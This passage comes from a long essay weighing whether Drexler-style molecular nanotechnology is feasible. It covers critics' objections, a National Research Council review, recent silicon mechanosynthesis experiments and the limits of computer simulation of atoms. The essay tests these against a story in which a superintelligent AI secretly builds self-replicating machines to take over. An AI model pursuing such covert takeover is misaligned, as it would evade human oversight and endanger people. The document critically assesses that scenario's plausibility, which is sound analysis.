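Richard Jones, a physicist then at the University of Sheffield, took the proposal more seriously than Smalley did, and his criticism is harder to answer. In *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, a post on his blog Soft Machines, he wrote that *Nanosystems* is careful, contains no obvious errors and breaks no physical laws. But he argued that many vital components were still "black boxes" and would be far harder to build than their advocates believed.

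*The future of nanotechnology* (Physics World, 2004) describes three ways the physics changes when a machine is the size of a bacterium or smaller and has to work in water.

One is that water becomes, in effect, very thick. Physicists compare an object's tendency to keep moving with the drag of the fluid by a ratio called the Reynolds number,

Re = ρvL / μ

where ρ is the fluid's density, v the object's speed, L its length and μ the fluid's viscosity. For a human swimmer Re is around a million. For a machine one micron long (a thousandth of a millimetre) moving ten microns per second, it is about 0.00001. Such a machine stops almost the instant it stops pushing. The surrounding molecules also knock it about constantly, which is Brownian motion, and its own parts bend and flex with heat. Lastly, surfaces attract one another strongly at this scale, so that a tiny submarine would probably stick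 to the first thing it touched.

Cells use random jostling to carry molecules to where they are needed and sticky surfaces to pull parts together into larger structures, and their proteins work by changing shape. Jones argued that billions of years of evolution had tuned life to these conditions, and that engineers who want working nanomachines should copy its soft materials and its methods. He thought Drexler's rigid gears and bearings were poorly suited to nanoscale physics, which made them the approach "least likely to deliver results".

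Drexler wrote to Physics World to complain that Jones had criticised an artist's picture of a submarine and ignored *Nanosystems*, which covers surface forces, thermal motion and friction at length. He agreed that copying biology was useful for now, but expected the eventual machines to differ from cells as much as a jet differs from a bird. In *The future of nanotechnology; Drexler and Jones exchange letters*, Jones accepted that Drexler knew about these physical effects, but wrote that Drexler wanted to engineer around them, whereas cells exploit them.

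Drexler also objected that evolution never got to try machines that work without water, so we can't infer anything about such machines from the excellence of cells. Jones conceded much of this. He wrote that a design is optimal only for a particular environment, and he would not rule out molecular nanotechnology in a very good vacuum at 3 kelvin. That concession covers what might be possible in a laboratory. It doesn't extend to a machine that has to drift through the atmosphere and get into people's blood, because its insides would be at room temperature or warmer even if they were a vacuum.

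In a later post on Soft Machines, *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*, Jones turned his doubts into research questions. His list of objections is the most specific in this literature, and advocates answered several of them.

One objection is that the gears and bearings in Drexler's designs may not hold their shape. They are small, oddly shaped clusters of atoms with strained bonds and a great deal of surface. Experiments on clean surfaces show that the atoms very often shift into an arrangement that simple modelling doesn't predict, and some small diamond clusters grow a skin like graphite. These findings cast doubt on the designers' assumption that a part would be stable as long as each atom had the right number of bonds and none was too distorted. Freitas and Merkle (2008), in *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology*, answered that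 most diamond nanocrystals don't turn to graphite if their surfaces are properly passivated (their loose bonds are capped, for example with hydrogen). That is a good answer for a finished block of diamond, but it applies less clearly to a strained gear, or to a half-built part whose caps a tool has just removed to add the next atoms.

When a reader of the blog pointed to the 2006 calculations on the carbon placement tool, Jones welcomed them but said they tested a single step. Nobody had calculated whether the gears such steps were supposed to build would keep their shape.

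**Thermal noise.** Jones agreed with Drexler's method for calculating how much an arm wobbles, but Drexler had applied it to only one design, the tip of a positioning arm. The tip's error must stay below the width of an atom, and Jones doubted that this was enough. Simulations of more complex machines usually attach them to fixed points, but real mountings would wobble too. Freitas and Merkle replied, correctly, that diamond-like motors don't need thermal noise to run, unlike biological ones. That doesn't answer Jones's question, which was whether they would run despite the noise.

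**Friction.** Both sides accept that clean diamond surfaces can slide past each other easily, especially when their atomic patterns don't line up. Freitas and Merkle noted that experiments had shown this effect, called superlubricity. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* cites simulations at NASA and Caltech in which gears and pumps ran well even above their intended speeds. Jones worried about the total heat, because these machines would have enormous internal surfaces and run at very high power. Where he could compare Drexler's friction estimates with simulations, the estimates were much too low. This heat would make the parts less stable.

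One reader suggested running the machines more slowly and at lower temperatures. That would probably help, but the takeover story relies on speed. If Drexler's machines ran a hundred times slower, forty doublings would take about fifteen months instead of a few days.

*Nanosystems* only outlines its design for an electric motor. The motor's charge has to cross a gap by quantum tunnelling, which is extremely sensitive to the gap's width, so wobble is a problem here too. Jones asked for a version specified atom by atom.

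Drexler's sealed machinery still has to take in raw materials. Biological pumps do something similar, but they are soft and sometimes let the wrong molecules through. Jones wanted a rigid valve that would admit one kind of molecule and exclude oxygen and water completely. A sympathetic reader proposed a "six sigma" standard instead, which in industry means about 3.4 errors per million. At that rate, a machine taking in a million molecules a second would admit three or four unwanted ones every second, each able to ruin a tool. Two such valves in a row would let through only about one a day if they failed independently of each other. The machine therefore needs several very good valves rather than a perfect one, and nobody had designed even one in full.

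Freitas wanted to build with diamond from the start, using scanning probes, while Drexler wanted to begin with soft, wet machines and work up to hard, dry ones. Jones could not see how anyone would get from the soft machines to the hard ones, because their environments and styles of design were completely incompatible. Yudkowsky's story follows Drexler's route and makes this transition in its fourth step, where a crude protein machine builds a better one.

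Freitas and Merkle called the items on such lists "research challenges, not showstoppers", and complained that diamond-like machinery had received no years of intense research, not the fifteen Jones had mentioned. In the comments on his own post, Jones quoted the physicist Laurence Eaves's reply to this kind of talk, "I don't see any show-starters." Jones compared the field with DNA nanotechnology, which also struggled for money. He found more than 500 papers among the work citing one important 1998 paper, and guessed that several hundred people worldwide were working on related problems. Molecular nanotechnology had a handful of papers and a tiny core of supporters. One supporter answered that scientists avoid the subject because it is bad for their careers, which may well be true. The lack of interest shows that few scientists expected the research to pay off, but it is much weaker evidence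 about what the research would have found.

### What living cells prove

Both sides in this dispute appeal to cells. At a public debate in Nottingham in August 2005, which Moriarty helped to write up, a speaker called the rotary enzyme ATP synthase and a virus that infects bacteria a "tremendous existence proof" of radical nanotechnology, then asked whether they also proved Drexler's version.

Bacteria show that neither heat nor quantum uncertainty rules out self-copying molecular machines. A bacterium takes in simple chemicals, follows stored instructions, builds molecules with nearly every atom in its proper place, and makes a complete copy of itself, in as little as 20 minutes if it has plenty of food. But it does this with flexible chain molecules in warm water. Bacteria don't show that a machine made of stiff parts could do the same in a vacuum, or that it would be stronger or faster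 if it could.

Yudkowsky thinks that something better than cells is plainly possible. For more than fifteen years he has argued, in various wordings, that weak van der Waals forces hold proteins together, and that machines with strong covalent bonds instead would far outdo them. In a covalent bond, atoms share electrons. Van der Waals forces are faint attractions between neighbouring molecules, which he compares to static cling. He told a TED audience about "covalently bonded equivalents of biology", and he now mostly says "covalently bonded bacteria" instead of "diamondoid bacteria".

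titotal, who had earlier criticised the diamond-based designs, objected that this is simply false. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and every link in the chain is covalent. The chain then folds up, and the bonds that pin the folds in place are mostly of other kinds:

| Type of bond | Typical energy (kJ per mole) | Where it occurs in proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Covalent | hundreds | all along the chain; sometimes as sulphur links between folds |
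| Hydrogen | about 10 | between neighbouring stretches of the chain |
| Van der Waals | 0.4 to 4 | between parts of the folded shape |

titotal counted roughly 90 per cent covalent bonds and 10 per cent hydrogen bonds in one common folded structure, so ordinary bacteria are already "covalently bonded". A biologist who hears the phrase will conclude that the speaker doesn't know any chemistry.

Yudkowsky replied that he had been talking about the weakest link. If you join steel beams with sticky tape, the structure is only as strong as the tape. Flesh likewise tears at its weak bonds, even though it has covalent bonds elsewhere. He withdrew the wording that biology "sticks to" ionic bonds and static cling, because wood is an obvious counterexample. He also admitted that the argument doesn't work for bone, which has bonds about as strong as diamond's and is weaker mainly because its structure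 is irregular and full of fault lines.

An organic chemist who checked titotal's essay thought that counting bonds was the wrong test, because many weak bonds in a row can hold better than one strong one. A single long strand pulled from a collagen fibre snaps before it slides free, because the hydrogen bonds along its length are stronger in total than the covalent bond that breaks. The chemist agreed with Yudkowsky that some proteins keep their shape mostly through non-covalent forces, and with titotal on most other points.

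So titotal was right about the sentences Yudkowsky wrote, and Yudkowsky was right that diamond is harder than flesh and that weak bonds are a large part of the reason. But hardness has little to do with whether anyone can build the machine, and for building, weak bonds are often an advantage. The thermal energy available at room temperature is about 2.5 kJ per mole. A hydrogen bond is only about four times that, so heat alone breaks and remakes it constantly, and an enzyme can hold a molecule with a few such bonds and then let it go. Pulling the germanium tool away from its carbon pair took 4.35 electronvolts, which is about 420 kJ per mole, or some forty hydrogen bonds' worth. Smalley's sticky fingers are what a designer gets by using strong bonds for everything. (The chemist did note that some small, stiff catalysts work well, so flexibility is not strictly necessary.)

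Yudkowsky also argues that cells aren't the best possible machines because evolution moves by small changes, each of which has to be useful by itself, so it rarely finds a design that needs several new parts at once. A wheel and a bearing, for example, are each useless without the other. He knew of only three cases in which evolution had invented a freely rotating wheel. Two of them, ATP synthase and the bacterial flagellum, have proved so useful that life has kept them ever since. He suspects that enzymes able to make diamond are also possible, but that they would need perhaps three lucky changes together.

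This is a good reason to think that better designs exist, and titotal accepts that they probably do, but it doesn't show how hard they are to find. In titotal's view, evolution has had three billion years of planet-wide trial and error, so anyone in a hurry, including a superhuman AI, would do better to build on DNA and proteins than to start again.

Yudkowsky says he moved away from the word "diamondoid" because it makes people worry that nobody knows how to build diamond by mechanosynthesis. He now means any tightly bonded material made of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen. This broader definition avoids the objections to the carbon placement tool, but it also weakens his argument because Freitas and Merkle's supporting calculations, which they did in detail for diamond, no longer apply.

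### "Grey goo is unlikely"

The most thorough attack from the side of biology is a 2023 essay by the blogger bhauth, "Grey goo is unlikely". Grey goo is the nickname for self-copying machines that spread out of control and consume the living world. bhauth asks whether microscopic machines that work on different principles from life could ever beat it, and goes through more than a dozen proposed improvements. The main arguments are these:

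- Metal parts would corrode, and a machine made largely of a scarce element could not multiply in the wild. Even algae often run short of iron, which they need only in tiny amounts.
- Without water inside, loose components would clump together. A vacuum would be worse, because every transporter that let molecules in would leak, and the pumping would take too much energy.
- Adding carbon to diamond at ordinary temperatures requires ingredients so reactive that they would destroy any enzyme that tried to make them, and they need a high vacuum.
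- Controlling a reaction means gripping one kind of molecule, driving the reaction and sensing when it has finished. bhauth argues that only flexible molecules can do all of this, and flexible molecules flop about too much for a rigid arm to aim them.

The last point leads to the essay's best argument. A machine with rigid arms would still have to get energy from sunlight or food and turn raw materials into the molecules that the arms place. If it uses enzymes for this, it also needs amino acids and a ribosome to build the enzymes from them, which amounts to a whole living cell. The arms would then be an extra system, needed only to build more arms.

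Readers disputed several of these points. One asked what was wrong with the carbon placement tools, which look nothing like enzymes and which researchers had already simulated. bhauth answered that they need a vacuum and reactive ingredients. Another reader noticed that many of the objections assume a single fix for each problem, when a designer could change several things together. For instance, a machine could send power through a vacuum wall by electricity or a turning shaft instead of energy-carrying molecules. It is also unclear whether the parts would clump, since Drexler's would sit on a frame rather than float about.

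bhauth's standard is whether a machine would be competitive with ordinary life. This is the right test for grey goo, which has to outgrow bacteria and algae. It is too strict for a weapon, which could reproduce slowly and waste energy as long as it eventually reached its targets. And a factory that receives purified gas and electricity from outside avoids the argument about needing a whole cell. Yudkowsky's machines can't avoid it, since they are supposed to live on sunlight and air. Of all the forms molecular nanotechnology might take, the one in his story is the most exposed to this essay. bhauth adds that none of this is meant to deny that a superintelligent AI could take over or kill most people in some other way.

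### The National Research Council's review

Drexler had asked Smalley to support an independent scientific review. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, produced the nearest thing to one when it reviewed the National Nanotechnology Initiative, the federal research programme. Congress had ordered the review, and one of its tasks was to determine the "technical feasibility of molecular self-assembly" for making materials and devices at the molecular scale. This wording fitted Drexler's proposal poorly, because he wanted machines to put molecules in place, whereas in self-assembly they drift into place on their own.

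The committee held a workshop of experts in February 2005. The National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006) explains that the committee considered self-assembly as chemists normally understand it separately from Drexler's kind of manufacturing, which it called "site-specific chemistry". The committee found self-assembly feasible for simple materials and devices. It thought self-assembly alone would probably not be enough for complicated products, because the chance of a mistake grows with the number of parts.

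The committee declined to judge whether Drexler's proposal was feasible, and it did not support Smalley's "never" either. It accepted that people could make theoretical calculations, but concluded that nobody could reliably predict the range of reactions such a system would eventually achieve, its error rate, its speed or its energy efficiency. Nor could anyone predict with confidence how complex or how perfect its products would be, or which line of research would lead to systems much better than biological ones. *Nanosystems* gives figures for several of these quantities. The committee fairly treated them as calculations that nobody had yet tied to an experiment, and did not find them wrong.

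It recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations that connect to the theoretical models. It also recommended that the proposal's supporters pick directions biochemists were not already pursuing, identify the basic experimental steps on which everything else depended, and plan small proof-of-principle studies that would be worth doing even if the larger vision failed. Freitas and Merkle responded with their own list of unsolved technical problems, which they had been adding to since 2001 and said was almost certainly incomplete.

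## Laboratory experiments: what has been built

By the time the National Research Council asked for experiments, physicists had been moving single atoms for more than 15 years. In 1990, Donald Eigler and Erhard Schweizer of IBM used the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope to drag xenon atoms across a nickel surface to spell the company's name. Xenon hardly bonds to anything, so the atoms were only resting on the metal. Physicists took longer to learn to move strongly bonded atoms. In 2008, Yoshiaki Sugimoto and colleagues in Japan pressed a microscope tip against a surface of tin and silicon until an atom on the tip changed places with one in the surface. They repeated the exchange to draw a pattern, working at room temperature and using only mechanical force.

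So researchers could already make a strong bond at a chosen spot by pushing with the tip. But Sugimoto's pattern lay flat within the surface, and the atom that reacted was whichever one happened to be at the end of the tip. Drexler, Freitas and Merkle wanted a tool with a reactive molecule that the designer had chosen in advance, so that they could plan a long series of different reactions.

### The Nottingham project

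Moriarty's group at Nottingham had spent about a decade pushing single molecules around on surfaces when he criticised Drexler's ideas at a public event in London. Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, who had published the 2003 nanofactory design, asked him to expand on this. Moriarty replied with an eight-page letter. Jones introduced it in December 2004 in Soft Machines' *Is mechanosynthesis feasible?* The correspondence that followed ran to 56 pages.

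Much of the first letter was about Freitas's plan to grow a diamond handle around the first tip molecule. Moriarty doubted that the crystal would grow into the inverted pyramid the plan needed. Phoenix answered that Freitas had a second option: lowering a broken microscope tip onto the molecule and letting the two bond. Moriarty pointed out that Freitas called this the inferior tool, because nobody could control where or how firmly the molecule attached. Phoenix had also written that other researchers had already grown such handles. Moriarty replied that they had grown diamond crystals from seed molecules, but not inverted pyramids.

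The two sides disagreed about how much such details matter. Advocates tended to say that if one reaction failed, they would try another. Jones thought that every reaction they discarded took them further from a machine that could build anything chemistry allows. Hal Finney, a reader of the blog, objected that Moriarty had found no technical error in Drexler's work and was only complaining that Drexler couldn't show a prototype. Moriarty said he wasn't asking for one, and that he would have been willing to try the experiment himself if Drexler's work had contained a coherent strategy for the very first steps.

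In a comment under Soft Machines' second post of that title, Moriarty wrote that no laboratory had made the scheme's most basic tool work. The tool is meant to pull a hydrogen atom off a surface with an ethynyl radical, a pair of carbon atoms made very reactive by an unused bond at one end. Experimenters had removed hydrogen from silicon with a voltage, but he didn't count that as mechanosynthesis. He didn't count work with a bare tip either, because the proposal depends on a chosen molecule doing the reacting. He also warned that a single success would not "open the flood gates" to molecular manufacturing.

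Moriarty and Freitas then agreed to work together. Moriarty asked readers not to take this as an endorsement, because the debate had made him more sceptical of Drexler's vision. He won a fellowship from a British research council for a project called "Digital Matter?", and the Nanofactory Collaboration announced that his experiments would begin in October 2008. According to titotal, his was the only experimental team to work on the collaboration's project.

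After ten months on diamond, the team had only a few poor images, and without clear ones nobody could have told whether a carbon pair had landed in the right place. Moriarty told titotal that one problem was the microscope tip, which needs a good atomic-scale point and keeps losing it. On silicon, an experimenter can restore the point with a voltage pulse, or by pushing the tip into the surface so that silicon coats it. Diamond is too hard for that, so the team had to move the tip to a metal sample, restore it there and move it back. A good surface is also far harder to prepare on diamond than on silicon, where heating the sample to about 1,200°C with an electric current and letting it cool routinely produces large flat areas.

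The project therefore never tested the carbon placement tools that Freitas and Merkle had calculated, so its failure isn't evidence against them. But the work stopped within a year because of a practical difficulty that none of the calculations included.

The team had more success after switching to silicon. It could flip a pair of silicon atoms from one tilt to the other using only the force of the tip, which made a tiny mechanical switch. No atoms moved from the tip to the surface, however. In an interview reported by IEEE Spectrum, Moriarty said he was still a sceptic, but he hoped that by 2040 a person could tell a computer to build a nanostructure and leave the details to it.

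### A missed timetable and a verdict of "fairly dead"

The Nanofactory Collaboration had planned four steps:

1. Make the diamond reactions work.
2. Use them to assemble complex structures under programmed control.
3. Run many tools in parallel.
4. Build a nanofactory.

titotal reports that the collaboration expected to finish the first three by 2023 and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030. Freitas also suggested, in The Kurzweil Library's *Mechanosynthesis toolset is important new step toward the nanofactory*, that "perhaps by the 2020s" the technology might begin to produce medical robots that destroy infections and cancer. Some earlier forecasts were bolder still. In 1999, Yudkowsky guessed that molecular nanotechnology would arrive no later than 2010.

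When titotal investigated in September 2023, nobody had completed even the first step. titotal found barely any mention of the subject in the literature after 2013 and called diamond mechanosynthesis "fairly dead". titotal guessed that nanofactories would take at least another 60 years at the current rate of research, if they were possible at all. But titotal didn't consider the work pseudoscience or a waste of money. The collaboration had received less funding than it wanted, and most good ideas in science fail.

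titotal was more hopeful about the soft, wet kind of nanotechnology, which is closer to the first stages of Drexler's path and of Yudkowsky's story. Chemists in Britain had built a molecular arm that picks up a cargo molecule, carries it across and puts it down, driven by changes in the acidity of the liquid around it. Another team had used a robot made of DNA to target tumours in mice. But this approach has trouble with size. GiveWell's *A conversation with Philip Moriarty on September 3, 2014* (2014) records his view that researchers had very little idea how to get from structures 20 nm across to structures of a millimetre. The parts also have to bind weakly at first, so that they can slide into place, and strongly afterwards, so that the product holds together.

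The verdict on diamond was a fair reading of the published papers, but later work has made it out of date for mechanosynthesis as a whole. Freitas and Merkle had continued their work with CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company funded by the Canadian government and the Canadian Bank Note Company. They were among the inventors on a mechanosynthesis patent dated 2023, the year titotal wrote. A search for journal articles would have missed most of their work.

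titotal had allowed that a new technique might revive the field, and had also suggested that the collaboration might have got something useful out of its calculations if it had looked at silicon as well as carbon. Both guesses turned out well.

### Inverted-mode STM

An ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope scans a flat sample with a sharp metal probe. The experimenter rarely knows exactly how the atoms at the end of the probe are arranged, and the arrangement changes whenever the probe touches something. This is a bigger problem for chemistry than for imaging, because the end of the probe is one of the two reacting substances. Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, avoided this problem by swapping the roles of the probe and the sample. They build on the probe, which ends in a flat silicon plateau,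 and use molecules standing on the sample as the sharp points.

The procedure goes like this:

1. The researchers etch a silicon pyramid about 0.2 millimetres tall and heat it to 1,200°C for five minutes. This leaves a clean, atomically flat plateau tens of nanometres across, which they coat with hydrogen. They can clean and reuse a probe at least a dozen times.
2. They scatter purpose-made molecules over a second piece of silicon. Each molecule has three legs that bond to the silicon, a body, and a head. The body is an adamantane cage, the simplest diamondoid of ordinary chemistry, with germanium in place of one carbon atom. The head is a pair of carbon atoms with an iodine cap.
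3. They scan the probe over the molecules. Each upright molecule acts as a fine tip pointing upwards, so it produces its own image of the plateau. Molecules that landed badly give faint images or none, and the researchers pass over them.
4. They choose a molecule and raise the voltage until the iodine cap comes off, which turns the head into an ethynyl radical.
5. They line up the radical with a chosen atom on the plateau, set the voltage to zero and bring the two surfaces 0.2 nm closer. Then they pull back and take another image. If nothing has changed, they try again 0.05 nm deeper, and so on until something does.
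6. They move the probe over a fresh molecule and use it to inspect the result. The fresh molecule can then carry out the next reaction at the same place.

With the voltage set to zero, no current flows, so electrons from the probe can't be breaking the bond. Heat can't be breaking it either, because the microscope runs at 4.4 kelvin. The researchers calculated that while the surfaces are still some distance apart, the hydrogen atom has to cross an energy barrier of about 1.2 eV to leave the silicon, more than 3,000 times the thermal energy at that temperature. As the surfaces approach, the barrier shrinks to zero and the atom moves to the carbon, where its energy is about 2 eV lower. The position of the probe triggers the reaction and a chosen molecule carries it out, so this is mechanosynthesis even by Moriarty's strict definition.

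The method also avoids one difficulty with the earlier carbon placement tools, which needed reloading after every use. Each molecule reacts once, and the researchers move on to the next. This works for an experiment with a surface full of molecules, but a factory would need a constant supply of new molecules or a way to recharge the used ones.

### Hydrogen, carbon and silicon

In December 2025, Barrera and colleagues reported removing a single hydrogen atom in 27 of 28 trials. They used the tool that Moriarty had said nobody had demonstrated, although they worked on silicon, not diamond. In the one failed trial, a molecule broke between approaches, so the next push went too deep and stripped hydrogen from a large area.

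The figure of 27 counts every trial that removed a single hydrogen atom, whether or not it was the intended one. Seven of those trials removed the wrong atom, so the researchers hit their target in 20 of 28, or 71 per cent. They did better when removing a second atom near the first: they removed an atom in all 24 trials, and it was the intended one in 21. Some misses can also be repaired, because the gap left by a missing hydrogen atom can hop to the neighbouring site, and the researchers could make it hop back by scanning over it.

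Building anything also requires adding atoms, which Cowie and colleagues reported doing in May 2026. They first used voltage pulses to remove two hydrogen atoms from the plateau, one on each side of a trough between rows of silicon atoms. Then they brought an activated molecule up between the two gaps with the voltage at zero. In their simulations, the pair of carbon atoms bonds to the silicon at one gap. As the molecule withdraws, the pair's bond to the germanium breaks, and the pair tips over and bonds at the other gap too.

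This worked in 184 of 197 attempts (93 per cent). The carbon pairs stayed in place for days to weeks, and the team arranged nine of them in an X. It also added another pair on top of one already in place, which formed a new carbon-carbon bond and a four-atom chain, a structure not previously reported on silicon.

When the molecule withdraws, it can either leave its carbon behind or take it back. In the earlier simulations of the germanium tool, it was hard to settle which would happen. Here, Cowie and colleagues calculated that the two bonds under tension are almost equally strong, at 5.20 eV for germanium-carbon and 5.14 eV for silicon-carbon, so if anything the carbon should have come away with the molecule. In practice it nearly always stayed behind. This is good evidence against Smalley's claim that a tool can't release what it carries. It is weaker evidence for the 2006 simulations,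 because the older tool held its carbon by two germanium bonds instead of one and was meant for diamond.

The state of the surface mattered as much as the tool. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, June 2026) reports using the same kind of molecule on bare silicon, without the hydrogen coating. The molecule left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts, and in many of the others it pulled a silicon atom out of the surface. The carbon also settled in several different positions. The results were so unpredictable that the team could aim only for specific structures that took about five steps or fewer. With the hydrogen coating, the two gaps are the only open sites nearby, so there are far fewer ways for the transfer to go wrong.

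Blue and colleagues then tried to make the unwanted reaction the only one. They replaced the germanium atom in the molecule's body with carbon, which holds the head more tightly, and shortened the legs. The new molecule removed a silicon atom in all 63 trials at 4 kelvin and all 100 at 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, and never left any carbon behind. They credit the change of atom, probably correctly, but they also changed the legs, so the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. The molecule could still fail occasionally, since even with a true failure rate of 2 per cent, about one in 27 sets of 163 trials would have no failures.

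They used this tool to remove about ten silicon atoms in a row and carve an L shape. In another experiment, one reaction left a stray silicon atom on the surface. They saw it in the image and removed it with a further step.

### How success rates multiply

Cowie and colleagues built a pattern of eight carbon atoms in four steps and counted how often each step worked when the previous one had succeeded. Multiplying the four rates gives the chance that an attempt completes all four steps without a mistake.

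| Step | Successes | Success rate | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place a carbon pair | 184 of 197 | 93% | 93% |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% | 91% |
| Extend one pair to four atoms | 45 of 49 | 92% | 83% |
| Extend the other pair to four atoms | 27 of 32 | 84% | 70% |

So about 70 per cent of attempts should produce the finished pattern. This estimate is a little high, because the rates don't include preparing the gaps in the hydrogen.

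The last step was the least reliable. In a recurring fault, the new carbon seems to have bonded to the neighbouring finished chain, either immediately or later. If crowding is the cause, success rates may fall as structures get denser. But 32 attempts are too few to be sure, and the true success rate for that step could be anywhere from 68 to 93 per cent.

Longer sequences are much less likely to succeed. If each step works 93 per cent of the time, a hundred steps would all succeed about once in 1,400 tries (0.93<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.0007). Each step would need to work 99.3 per cent of the time to give an even chance of completing all hundred. Drexler's four-million-atom arm, built two atoms at a time, would need a failure rate of no more than about one in three million steps to have an even chance of being built without an error.

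These figures assume that any mistake ruins the product. But the researchers in these experiments take an image after every approach, so they can see a mistake and may be able to correct it. If they could undo every failure and try again, a hundred steps with a 93 per cent success rate per step would always be completed eventually, after about 108 attempts. If they could repair nine failures in ten, the sequence would succeed about 47 per cent of the time, compared with 0.07 per cent if they could repair none. Being able to fix mistakes therefore improves the odds more than raising the success rate per step by a few points.

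It isn't yet clear how many failures are repairable. Across the four steps, 24 of 351 attempts went wrong. In nine of these, the molecule took a hydrogen atom from a nearby site instead of depositing its carbon. A repair would mean putting that atom back, which looks possible. Taleana Huff, a co-author of the CBN papers, and her colleagues showed in 2017 that a probe can mechanically bond a single hydrogen atom to silicon. Another 11 failures left features that appeared only once and that the researchers couldn't explain. Those would be harder to fix, because a repair requires knowing what is there.

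### From a few atoms to a factory

Under the collaboration's own timetable, three of the four steps should have been complete three years ago. CBN has achieved a version of the first step on silicon and started the second. It has shown that a designed molecule can repeatedly make and break strong bonds at chosen places, and that a second reaction can build on the first. Drexler and Smalley disputed whether this was possible, and for these few reactions Drexler was right.

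The company has not built diamond. Its longest carbon chain has four atoms, and the carbon sits on silicon instead of forming a separate solid. So far, the company can only remove hydrogen, remove silicon, and add a carbon pair to silicon or to another carbon pair. Freitas and Merkle's scheme for building diamond needs nine tools.

The third step, running tools in parallel, hasn't begun. One probe works with one molecule at a time, and in each attempt the probe makes several approaches, with an image taken after each. Drexler's designs called for a million operations per second. Nobody has used the method to make a moving part, let alone a machine that could copy itself. The method also needs a very good vacuum and temperatures close to absolute zero. Only silicon removal has worked at 77 kelvin, and no reaction has yet worked at room temperature.

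Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, a sympathetic article from an organisation concerned with cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later), argues that the cold may not matter much. A product doesn't have to be made in the conditions in which it works. Computer chips, for instance, are made in vacuum chambers and run on a desk. This is a good answer for a factory, but not for the free-floating machines in Yudkowsky's story, which would have to manufacture in the open air.

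The experiments also follow a different route from that of his AI, which starts with proteins. CBN starts with hard materials and a custom-built microscope cooled by liquid helium. Its success makes the later stages of the story, in which machines build with strong bonds, somewhat more believable. It doesn't make the step from proteins to those machines more believable, and Jones could not see how to make that step.

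All three papers come from one company. Every author of the silicon paper works or has worked there, and the company has applied for patents on the methods. It treats the underlying data as proprietary, although academics can request access to some of it. This is ordinary for a commercial laboratory, but it makes independent replication more valuable than usual. Biostasis, which is enthusiastic about the results, lists such replication among the open questions. Damian Allis, a co-author of the hydrogen paper, also welcomed that experiment early on, calling it "the first big/very small step" on his blog, Somewhereville.

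Outside confirmation of what the products are would be especially useful, because the microscope doesn't show directly which element an atom is. The researchers identify a carbon pair by comparing its image with a simulated one and by checking that the molecule that delivered it has changed in the expected way. For the four-atom chain, the simulation predicts a dark line that the real images don't show, which the researchers attribute to limited resolution. The silicon results are better supported, because some of the holes the team made look identical to natural defects that surface scientists have studied for decades.

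Moriarty's forecasts are a rough benchmark for the pace of this progress. In 2014 he told GiveWell that, optimistically, researchers might be able to build small three-dimensional objects atom by atom in about 30 years, and that silicon was a more promising material than diamond. He was right about silicon. A chain of four carbon atoms rising above the surface barely counts as a three-dimensional object, but his date is still about 18 years away.

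## Whether advanced AI could shorten the work

The AI in Yudkowsky's story has to get much further than CBN has, in about a week, with hardly any trial and error and without anyone noticing. titotal, who guessed that human researchers would need at least 60 years, doubted that AI could speed up the work that much. titotal gave the reasons in two essays, the one on "diamondoid bacteria" and an earlier one on the limits of computational physics, titotal's own field.

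The story depends on calculation replacing experiment. If an AI could calculate exactly how any group of atoms would behave, it could design a whole machine on a computer and expect it to work the first time. Otherwise it would have to build things, watch them fail and try again, which takes time however clever the AI is.

### What a computer can calculate about atoms

In principle, a single equation, Schrödinger's, covers nearly all of chemistry. It describes electrons with a wavefunction, which has a value for every possible arrangement of all the electrons at once. Electrons repel one another, so a physicist can't solve the equation for each one separately. Suppose we divide space into K points along each of its three dimensions. One electron then has K<sup>3</sup> possible positions, and N electrons have

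K<sup>3N</sup>

possible arrangements. The smallest unit of table salt, one sodium atom and one chlorine atom, has 28 electrons. With only ten points in each dimension, its wavefunction needs 10<sup>84</sup> numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Each extra electron multiplies that by a thousand.

Density functional theory (DFT), the method Freitas and Merkle used for their carbon tool, avoids this explosion. It rests on a theorem that the lowest energy of a group of atoms depends only on the electron density, which is the concentration of electrons at each point in space. The density takes one number per point, however many electrons there are, so salt on the same coarse grid needs 1,000 numbers. But nobody knows the exact formula for calculating the energy from the density, so physicists use many competing approximations for the part that covers the subtler ways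 electrons avoid one another.

DFT also gets expensive as systems grow. The cost typically rises with the cube of the number of electrons, so a system ten times larger takes a thousand times as much computing. A more accurate method called GW rises with the fourth power, or ten thousand times as much. titotal illustrated this with rough times for a 128-core computer:

| Electrons | Simple DFT | GW |
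|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

Faster computers therefore help less than one might expect, because a thousand times more computing power lets simple DFT handle a system only ten times larger. Going from the 250 or so atoms in the carbon tool simulations to the four million in Drexler's arm would take about four trillion times as much computing power.

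Engineers wouldn't design an arm that way, though. They can keep DFT for the spot where the reaction happens. Where no bonds form or break, they can use methods that treat atoms roughly as balls joined by springs and need much less computation. A commenter under the essay, who runs a molecular nanotechnology company and mostly agreed with titotal, expected AI to help greatly with this mechanical side of the design.

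Accuracy is the bigger worry. titotal's example is the band gap, a range of energies that electrons in a material cannot have, which determines, for example, the colour of an LED. Simple DFT often gets it wrong by a factor of two or more. Even the full version of GW was off by 8 per cent for diamond and 11 per cent for zinc oxide, and no existing method can guarantee an answer within 1 per cent for every material.

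Simple DFT is known to be poor at predicting band gaps, so this example makes the method look worse than it is for reactions. Even for reactions, though, Merkle and Freitas still expected typical errors of up to 0.14 eV, and an error of that size in an energy barrier changes the predicted speed of a reaction at room temperature about 200-fold. In CBN's carbon transfer, for example, the two bonds that might break were too close in the calculation to predict which one would, and the researchers found out by physically pulling on them.

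### What the calculation leaves out

A calculation also describes an ideal sample. Even a perfect solution of Schrödinger's equation won't give you the band gap of a real block of silicon until you know its temperature and pressure, which impurities it contains, and how much of each.

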